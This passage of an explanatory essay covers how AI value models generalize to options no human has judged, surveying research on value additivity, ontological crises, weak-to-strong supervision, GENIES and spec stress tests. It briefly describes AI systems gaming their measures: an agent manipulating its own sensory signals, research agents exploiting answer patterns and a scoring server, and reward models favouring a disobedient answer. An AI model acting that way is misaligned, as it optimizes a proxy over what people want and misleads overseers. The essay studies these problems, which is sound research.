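A neural network can represent interactions, and it will learn this one if the data include some forced operations. But it isn't guaranteed to extrapolate. Dong and Ma point out that even quite simple networks can agree perfectly on the training data and behave very differently outside it. So a developer can have either guaranteed extrapolation or a function that can represent the importance of consent, but not both.

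### Are values additive?

In 1903, the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that some things are *organic unities*, whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. He thought that a beautiful object nobody ever sees and bare awareness each have little value, but that somebody's awareness of a beautiful object has a great deal. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives more everyday examples, such as a football team of mediocre players who coordinate well and beat a team of brilliant individualists.

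A common way of arguing about ethics also assumes additivity. In 1975 James Rachels described a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance, and another man who plans to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning and watches him die. The two seem equally wicked, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected that this follows only if the difference between killing and letting die adds the same amount in every case. Factors may combine in other ways. If one factor doubles the effect of another, for example, the difference it makes depends on how large that effect already is, and is zero when the effect is zero.

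Careful questioning of people doesn't avoid this problem. Merker and colleagues' robot isolates a feature by asking its user to compare two movements that differ mainly in that feature. The answer is good evidence of how much the feature matters for those two movements, but applying it to every other movement relies on the assumption Kagan criticised.

Jonathan Dancy goes further. His view, called *holism* about reasons, is that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against it in another. Enjoying something is usually a reason to do it, but a torturer's enjoyment makes the torture worse. The history of an outcome can matter too. Dancy's *Essentially Comparative Concepts* discusses Derek Parfit's claim that inequality doesn't make an outcome worse if it arises only because extra people exist. If that is right, a model that is given how well off everyone is, but not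 how they came to be so, lacks information it needs to judge the outcome.

Some things do seem to keep their value from case to case, though. Someone who breaks a promise in order to save a stranger's life has done the right thing but still owes an apology, which suggests that the promise still counted, but saving the life counted for more. Additivity also explains why hard choices feel like being pulled in two directions. Its defenders can often account for exceptions by describing the valued thing more narrowly. They may say that innocent enjoyment has a stable value even if enjoyment in general does not, and likewise for surgery that the patient agreed to.

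This defence may well succeed as philosophy, but it helps a machine much less, because every redescription adds a feature to the list. A learner can find out what "innocent" is worth only if that feature has varied in the training data. For everyday choices it probably has, since people have always had to deal with cruel jokes and unwanted favours. But new technology creates combinations of features that have never occurred.

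### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to *do* certain things and not just have the experience of doing them.

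Having a friend and feeling that you have one nearly always go together. Suppose a friendship is worth 10 points, of which $a$ come from the experience and $10 - a$ from the friend being real. In ordinary life, every value of $a$ from 0 to 10 fits people's choices equally well. In the machine, where there is only the experience, the imaginary friendship is worth $a$, so it could be worth anything from nothing to as much as a real one. In the same way, the contentment and report functions began to give different results when somebody invented the implant.

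A few cases from ordinary life help. A man may die happy without ever learning that his wife was unfaithful and his colleagues despised him. Most people would not want his life, however pleasant it felt, which suggests that $a$ is below 10. Such cases are weaker evidence about the machine, because the deceived man still has a real job and real children, and losing all contact with reality might be much worse than many small deceptions combined.

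Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a small version of this problem. Their robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On a new map, some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A robot that took its reward function literally sometimes drove to those squares, but a cautious robot went to the target that registered on both sensors. The equivalent policy for friendship is to help people find real friends whose company they also enjoy, which is good advice as long as that option exists.

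We could try to find $a$ by asking people directly about the machine. Most say that they would refuse, but their answers may not measure how much they value reality. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along, because of a mistake, and that they could either stay or go back to their real lives.

| What the students heard about their real lives | Chose to stay in the machine |
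|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 87% |

The prison result is easy to understand, since a bad enough reality can outweigh almost any other concern. The other two results are more surprising. If people refused Nozick's machine purely because they care about reality, nearly all the students should have wanted to leave, especially for a life of luxury. De Brigard concluded that people choose partly out of a preference for the life they are used to.

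Nozick's question was meant to separate experience from reality, but in it the real life was also the familiar one. A value model trained only on answers to his version could therefore learn to reward either reality or leaving things as they are. Still, about half of the students would have given up everything they had known, which is hard to explain unless they placed some value on reality.

### When the features themselves disappear

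Lava was missing from Alice's list of features. The opposite can happen too, when a machine learns that something on its list doesn't exist.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an *ontology* is the set of things that a model of the world contains. Suppose programmers tell a machine to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. The machine then replaces its physics with quantum theory, in which atoms are not basic and have no sharp boundaries. Its new model may not mention them at all, so its goal no longer refers to anything.

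De Blanc's solution is to match each state in the new model to the state in the old model that it most resembles, and give it the same value. If $U$ is the old value function and $\phi$ is the translation from new states to old ones, the new value of a state $x$ is $U(\phi(x))$. With a good translation, the machine should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same prediction as the new model would have given. The same should hold in the other direction.

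He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The computed translation matched the ends with the old ends and the squares next to them with the old inner squares. It split the new middle square, which had no counterpart, almost evenly between the two old inner squares. The agent's goal carried over perfectly to the right-hand end.

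The translation would have worked less well if the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left. It would have given that square a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. The middle square's value reflects how that square fits into the two models, and gives no information about whether anyone would want to stand there.

The copied woman is like a middle square. The old model has one person who agreed to the experiment, and the new one has two people who remember agreeing. A translation between the models could match both people to the original woman or give each of them half of her consent, but no doctor or court would know how to use half a consent.

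De Blanc's translation also depends only on what the agent can do and observe. An experience machine's imaginary friends produce the same observations as real friends. If they also respond in the same way to everything you do, the translation will match them with real friends and give them the same value. For a related reason, de Blanc rejects defining the goal purely in terms of sensory input, even though this would avoid the crisis because the input stays the same when the theory changes. An agent with such a goal cares about its signals and may manipulate them, while we care about the world.

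He describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and hopes that others will study how people cope with the same problem. People often do cope: physicists kept talking about temperature after they accepted quantum theory, and parents still love their children after learning that they are mostly empty space. A machine that learns from human writing also learns about friends and children directly, without having to define them in terms of atoms. Crises remain when the everyday concept itself becomes unclear. If people could be copied, for example, it would be unclear which copy was "the person who agreed".

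### Matching new objects to a person's intent

Language models offer a more practical way to relate new things to old ones. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that watches someone pack a paintbrush into a bag for an art class. Later it finds modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. The scrubber looks most like the paintbrush, and "toothbrush" is the most similar word, but the person would want the clay.

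GIFT works in three steps. A language model compares the person's demonstrations with the robot's default movements and writes down what the person seems to be trying to do, such as "pack art supplies". When new objects appear, the model matches each one to a training object that plays the same role or labels it a "distractor". The robot then applies its reward function unchanged, treating clay, for example, as if it were a paintbrush.

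The researchers tested this on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, and on a real robot arm. They measured how often the learned reward picked the movement that a person with the stated intent would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on packing a bag and storing things in a drawer, and by 7% on two simpler tasks. The same language model did worse when it had to match the objects without first working out the intent, often because it failed to identify which were relevant. The model was GPT-4o, from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

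A single demonstration with a paintbrush fits both "pack art supplies", which includes the clay, and "set aside painting supplies", which doesn't. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may choose the wrong level of generality, and that their system can't yet detect its own uncertainty or decline to answer. They could check the model's choices in the simulations because they had written the true intents themselves.

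They also prove that matching causes only a small error if the matched objects are similar enough. The proof assumes that objects similar with respect to the intent have similar rewards. That is reasonable for clay and paintbrushes, but for an option no human has judged, it assumes what needs to be shown. The working system goes further and treats every match as exact, so the clay gets the same reward as the paintbrush.

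A more serious limitation is the "distractor" category, which the instructions tell the language model to use for any object without a strong match. Suppose the intent is to keep liquids away from electronics, and a cat is asleep on the table. The cat is not electronic, so the language model labels it a distractor, and the robot may carry hot coffee over it. The language model has learned that hot coffee hurts cats and that lava destroys robots. But it can pass on that knowledge only by comparing the new object to an old one, and nothing in training mattered in the way a cat does. Alice's terrain program had much the same defect, because it had to classify lava as dirt, grass or target.

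In the town, the implant's score depends on the sentence that the language model writes. If the model infers that people chose clean water in order to be content, the implant matches nothing and counts as a distractor. If it infers that they wanted to report being content, the implant matches clean water and gets the same score. A current model would almost certainly write that people wanted to be content, because it has read so much about what people want.

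## Predicting value generalization: tests when no human has judged the options

A current language model would almost certainly give the implant a low score, and most people would agree. But stranger options will come up, and a developer who plans to rely on a model's scores needs a way to check them. Researchers normally compare a model's answers with an answer key, which doesn't exist for an option that no human has judged.

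Because no human has judged the options, some researchers test the learner on questions that people can answer, hiding the answers from it and checking whether it finds them anyway. Others measure something that doesn't require known answers, such as whether several models agree or how predictable the side effects of training are.

### The side effects of training on one value

Teaching a model one value can change how it treats other values. For example, training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding and tests whether developers could predict such effects before training.

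The researchers started with 66 values from Claude's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and preferring reversible actions to irreversible ones. They trained many copies of four open models, each copy on a single value, using either 4,000 preference comparisons or 5,000 demonstrations. Public collections contained enough comparisons for only 49 of the values, so the analysis covers training on those 49. They then tested each copy on all 66 values, in about 11,000 scenarios where two values called for different actions. Another language model scored how well each response followed each value.

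If a model scores $a$ on a value before training and $a'$ afterwards, the effect of the training is

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model scores 0.6 for preferring reversible actions, and a developer trains it to avoid a preachy tone. If the score for reversible actions rises to 0.8, the training has closed half of the distance to a perfect 1, so $G$ is 0.5. If it drops to 0.3, the model has lost half of its score, so $G$ is −0.5. The average effect on the value a copy was trained on was between 0.26 and 0.42, so the training worked, though far from completely. Excluding those cases leaves 3,185 side effects to predict for each combination of base model and training method.

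The best predictions came from the base model's *activations*, the numbers its network computes while it processes text. For each value, the researchers had the base model write answers that supported the value and others that opposed it. The average difference between the two sets' activations gives a direction for that value. The researchers measured how closely the directions for each pair of values line up, and checked whether the pairs that line up best are also those where training on one value most strengthens the other. They compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

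The best activation-based methods reached 0.45. Comparing the written definitions of the values gave 0.05, which is hardly better than guessing. Comparing the text of the example answers, without using the model's activations, did much better. So a large part of the improvement came from using examples of the values in practice instead of their definitions.

No similarity-based method could have reached 1, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training effects can be one-way. For example, training a model on honesty might make it less preachy, even if training it to be less preachy doesn't make it more honest. Liu and colleagues calculated that this asymmetry limits any symmetrical measure to about 0.89, so it explains only a small part of the shortfall.

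### What a correlation of 0.45 is good for

If the similarities and effects are normally distributed, a method with a rank correlation of 0.45 will put two side effects in the right order about 65% of the time, compared with 52% for the written definitions and 50% for chance. A developer who can test only a fifth of the side effects, and picks those with the lowest predictions, would find about half of the worst tenth, rather than the fifth they would find by picking at random.

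That does reduce the testing needed, but half of the worst side effects would still go untested. The method is useful for deciding what to test first, but it doesn't justify skipping the rest. It also predicts only a ranking, so it doesn't show how large an effect will be, or even whether training will strengthen or weaken a value.

A developer could do better by training a small model and measuring the effects. These effects correlated at 0.87 to 0.94 across different base models trained the same way, whether on comparisons or on demonstrations. When one model was trained on comparisons and the other on demonstrations, the correlation was only 0.58 to 0.69, even with the same base model. This is consistent with Christian and colleagues' finding that reward models keep some of their base model's leanings, because $G$ measures change, and two models can change in the same way from different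 starting points. The models in each group also shared their training data, and all of them shared the test scenarios and the judge, which probably made the results more alike.

The models represented the values in similar ways too. The average correlation between two models' similarity tables was 0.84. Liu and colleagues see this as early evidence that different language models share a map of values.

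All these figures concern what a model will do, not what it should do. With a perfect prediction, a developer might learn that training a model to validate people's emotions will make it give more weight to reports of contentment, but would still need to know whether that was a mistake. The scenarios were also quite ordinary, such as deciding whether to prune roses before a frost. The researchers left out values about extreme risks because models tended to refuse to write the opposing examples. Some of those values matter most when a system can do things that nobody has done before.

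### Weak teachers and strong students

No human rater can properly check a million lines of complicated code, even though whether it does what the user wanted is a matter of fact. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), introduced a way to study this problem, using a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of a future AI.

They first trained the small model, the teacher, on correct answers. The teacher then labelled new examples, making plenty of mistakes, and the large model, the student, trained on those labels. For comparison, another copy of the large model trained on the correct answers, which the researchers had kept hidden from the student. The result is the *performance gap recovered*:

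$$\frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct answers} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 70% and the copy with correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The student could have learned to copy the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better than that, because a large pretrained model may already be able to do the task, in which case the labels only have to specify which task to do.

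In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied the same problem with newer models. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods, and then nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 spent five days developing their own.

| Task | Training method | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks (2023) | Teacher's labels alone | About 50% |
| Language tasks (2023) | Teacher's labels, plus a bonus for confidence in the student's own answers | Nearly 80% |
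| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer (2023) | Teacher's labels alone | About 10% |
| Predicting which chatbot answer is preferred (2026) | Best method tuned by the researchers | 23% |
| Predicting which chatbot answer is preferred (2026) | Best method found by the agents | 97% |

The low figures for preferences in 2023 mattered because reward models are meant to predict preferences. The agents' 97% result suggests that weak labels can be enough, at least for one pair of small models on one kind of data.

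However, the agents used an answer key to find their method. They could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked and keep whatever raised the score. A developer can't search this way for the method that values implants best. A method found on one task might still work on others, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse. One of the top methods brought no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model.

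Some of the agents' methods did not involve learning from a teacher. One agent found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct and told the student to pick it. Wen and colleagues disqualified such entries, but they warn that methods exploiting patterns like this also did well on the harder test questions set aside to catch them.

The teacher in the original experiment had an easier job than a human would, because it had trained on the same kind of examples that it labelled. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) instead trained a weak image classifier on clear photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of distortion. For 11 of the 19, the strong student ended up worse than its teacher because it had learned the teacher's mistakes along with the task.

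Their remedy uses several teachers. The student starts with examples on which all the teachers agree, then learns how much weight to give each teacher. It usually gave the most weight to the best one, without seeing any correct answers. In one test, teachers trained on comparisons about helpfulness supervised a student on harmlessness, and the remedy beat the best alternative by 33%. The remedy depends on at least one teacher judging the new material reasonably well, and there may be no such teacher for an option that is new to all of humanity.

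### A wind tunnel for reward models

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing how reward models generalize in cases people can check, as a stand-in for cases they can't. For example, a developer who can't check how a model judges plans for advanced research can still check whether a model trained on easy questions also judges hard ones correctly. The researchers assembled 69 such tests. In each, a reward model learned from one set of questions and then had to pick the better of two answers to questions of a different kind.

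A model based on LLaMA-30B that had learned to judge answers about Python programming picked the better answer about American history 84% of the time. At first, this seemed to show that the model had learned to recognise whether an answer follows the instructions.

The researchers then wrote questions where the answer that follows the instructions is less attractive in other ways. In a simplified example, the user asks for an animal that barks and says not to answer in capitals, even though an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary requests often scored the disobedient answer higher. They seemed to give high scores to answers that sounded like people who write on the internet, and such a person might well take the money. These people mostly give sensible answers to ordinary questions, so the models' scores on those questions had looked like good judgment.

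The reward model's choices matched the correct answers 66% of the time on average. They matched the choices of a much cruder rule, which picks whichever answer the original language model gives a higher probability, 70% of the time. Larger models did better when only the subject or difficulty changed, but on average they did no better on the questions designed to expose a wrong rule.

Clymer and colleagues made the 15 most difficult and varied tests into a benchmark and tried seven training methods on it. The best method scored close to chance or worse on six of the 15. The method with the highest accuracy on familiar data, 94%, generalised less well than one with 86%. Newer models follow instructions far better than LLaMA-30B did, but the episode still illustrates how a wrong rule can give the right answers after a dramatic change of subject and yet fail on one well-chosen question.

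### Models that agree with one another

It seems reassuring if models from different companies all reject the implant. Checking whether they agree is worthwhile because disagreement often exposes a real problem. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models from four companies more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another, such as a question about whether an internet provider should charge poor rural areas less than rich cities. In more than 70,000 cases, some models clearly favoured a value that others opposed.

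The researchers also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's model spec. All five broke it 5 to 13 times as often in the cases where models disagreed most, frequently because the spec contradicted itself or was ambiguous. So developers can use disagreement between models to find questions they have not settled.

Agreement is harder to interpret, because models from different companies can share a mistake just as members of an ensemble can. For example, 12 companies might each hire their own raters but all show them the results of a satisfaction survey, because that is the easiest way to summarise life in a town. All 12 models would then learn the report function, even though the companies had no contact. Real language models have even more in common, since they learn from much the same human writing.

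### Models that agree with themselves

A model's answers should also be consistent. If it prefers A to B, it should still prefer A when B is listed first. Burns and colleagues suggest consistency as one of the few properties of a good value model that developers can measure without knowing any correct answers. One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93% of the gap, relied heavily on consistency.

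Consistency tests catch carelessness, but the report function passes all of them. It gives each option a single number, so its rankings can never contradict one another. The contentment function with every sign reversed also passes, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair. The same problem arose in the agents' method, part of which searched the student's activations for a pattern that gave consistent answers. The search could separate better answers from worse ones but couldn't determine which group was which. The agents' program resolved this by choosing the assignment that agreed with most of the teacher's labels.

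Liu and colleagues also trained models on six values at once, using 64 different sets of values. They then inserted a reply that violated those values into each model's conversation, as if the model had written it. Models whose six values were more alike inside the network were more likely to return to them afterwards, with a correlation of 0.43. Coherent values therefore seem more stable. But six values that all favoured good survey results over good lives would also be coherent, and a model that had learned them might be harder to correct.

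### Looking inside

Activations can contain information that a model's answers don't show. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate from a weak teacher's activations whether the teacher's label was right. The student then learned only from the labels that the network rated most likely to be right. On general-knowledge questions, this worked about as well as training on correct answers in five of eight cases, and better in one.

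The small network had to learn from questions with known answers what a correct label looks like. It worked on new collections of multiple-choice questions but did worse when moved from multiple choice to chess puzzles. Clymer and colleagues found a similar limit. Their best method also relied on finding a direction in the activations that separates good answers from bad, and they concluded from its six failures that the direction often had little to do with following instructions.

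Suppose developers search a value model for its representation of contentment. They give it descriptions of many happy and unhappy towns, find a direction that separates the two, and confirm that options further along this direction get higher scores. In all of those towns, people's reports matched their feelings, so the direction may represent reports of contentment rather than contentment itself. If it does, the developers' label "contentment" would be wrong, and the model would still favour the implant.

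Adding the case of the prisoners who praise the warden to the tests would show whether the direction represents only what people report. As with training examples, though, someone has to think of the case before it can be added.

### Does success on hidden answers justify trust?

Transfer to hidden answers is the strongest of these kinds of evidence because only it compares a model with answers people believe are correct. But a value model could pass every test of this kind and still be wrong about the implant. Suppose it scores each option by predicting the rating a person would give after a short look. If the hidden answers are human ratings, it gets all of them right. It also correctly predicts that someone who watched the smiling residents for a few minutes would approve of the implant, so it gives the implant a high score.

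Burns and colleagues expect this to become a greater danger as models get better at predicting what people will say. Their student models had not learned to imitate small language models, so copying the teacher may have been unusually hard for them. The students had also been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well, and no such text will exist for a model that has to judge something beyond human ability.

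One defense of these tests is that people have to use any useful instrument in conditions where they haven't checked it. Archaeologists tested radiocarbon dating on objects of known age, then used it on objects of unknown age. Similarly, a training method that works across dozens of very different changes probably isn't relying on a quirk of one dataset, so it seems to deserve more credit than one that failed on all of them.

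Physicists can say when radiocarbon dating will fail because they know why it works, but Burns and colleagues list why weak-to-strong generalization works, and when it will fail, as unsolved questions. The hidden questions also differ unavoidably from the real ones, because somebody already knows their answers. In GENIES, each pair contains a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one. A model could get every such pair right without having to recognise a question that may not have an answer yet, like that of the copied woman.

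How much to trust a good result depends on why nobody has judged the option. If it is too long or technical, but people would agree about it once they understood it, the tests are quite informative, because researchers can make the questions steadily harder and see whether accuracy falls. If the option separates two things that have always gone together, as the implant does, even a thousand successes are weak evidence unless one of the tests separated the same two things. If people would still disagree after understanding everything, a high score on settled questions is no reason to accept the model's answer. Failure is easier to interpret, because a method that fails on the $100 question shouldn't be trusted with stranger options.

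A harder test would leave a whole invention out of the model's training data. Until the middle of the twentieth century, no machine could keep a patient's heart beating for long after her brain had permanently stopped working. Researchers could train a model only on text from before that time, describe such a patient, ask whether she was alive, and compare the model's answer with the one most countries have since adopted, that she is dead. This would come much closer to the case of the implant, because nobody whose writing was in the training data would have met such a patient. Still, as with the ban on the flying wedge, people may have decided the question rather than discovered the answer, so an answer of "alive" wouldn't necessarily show that the model had failed to learn what people valued at the time.
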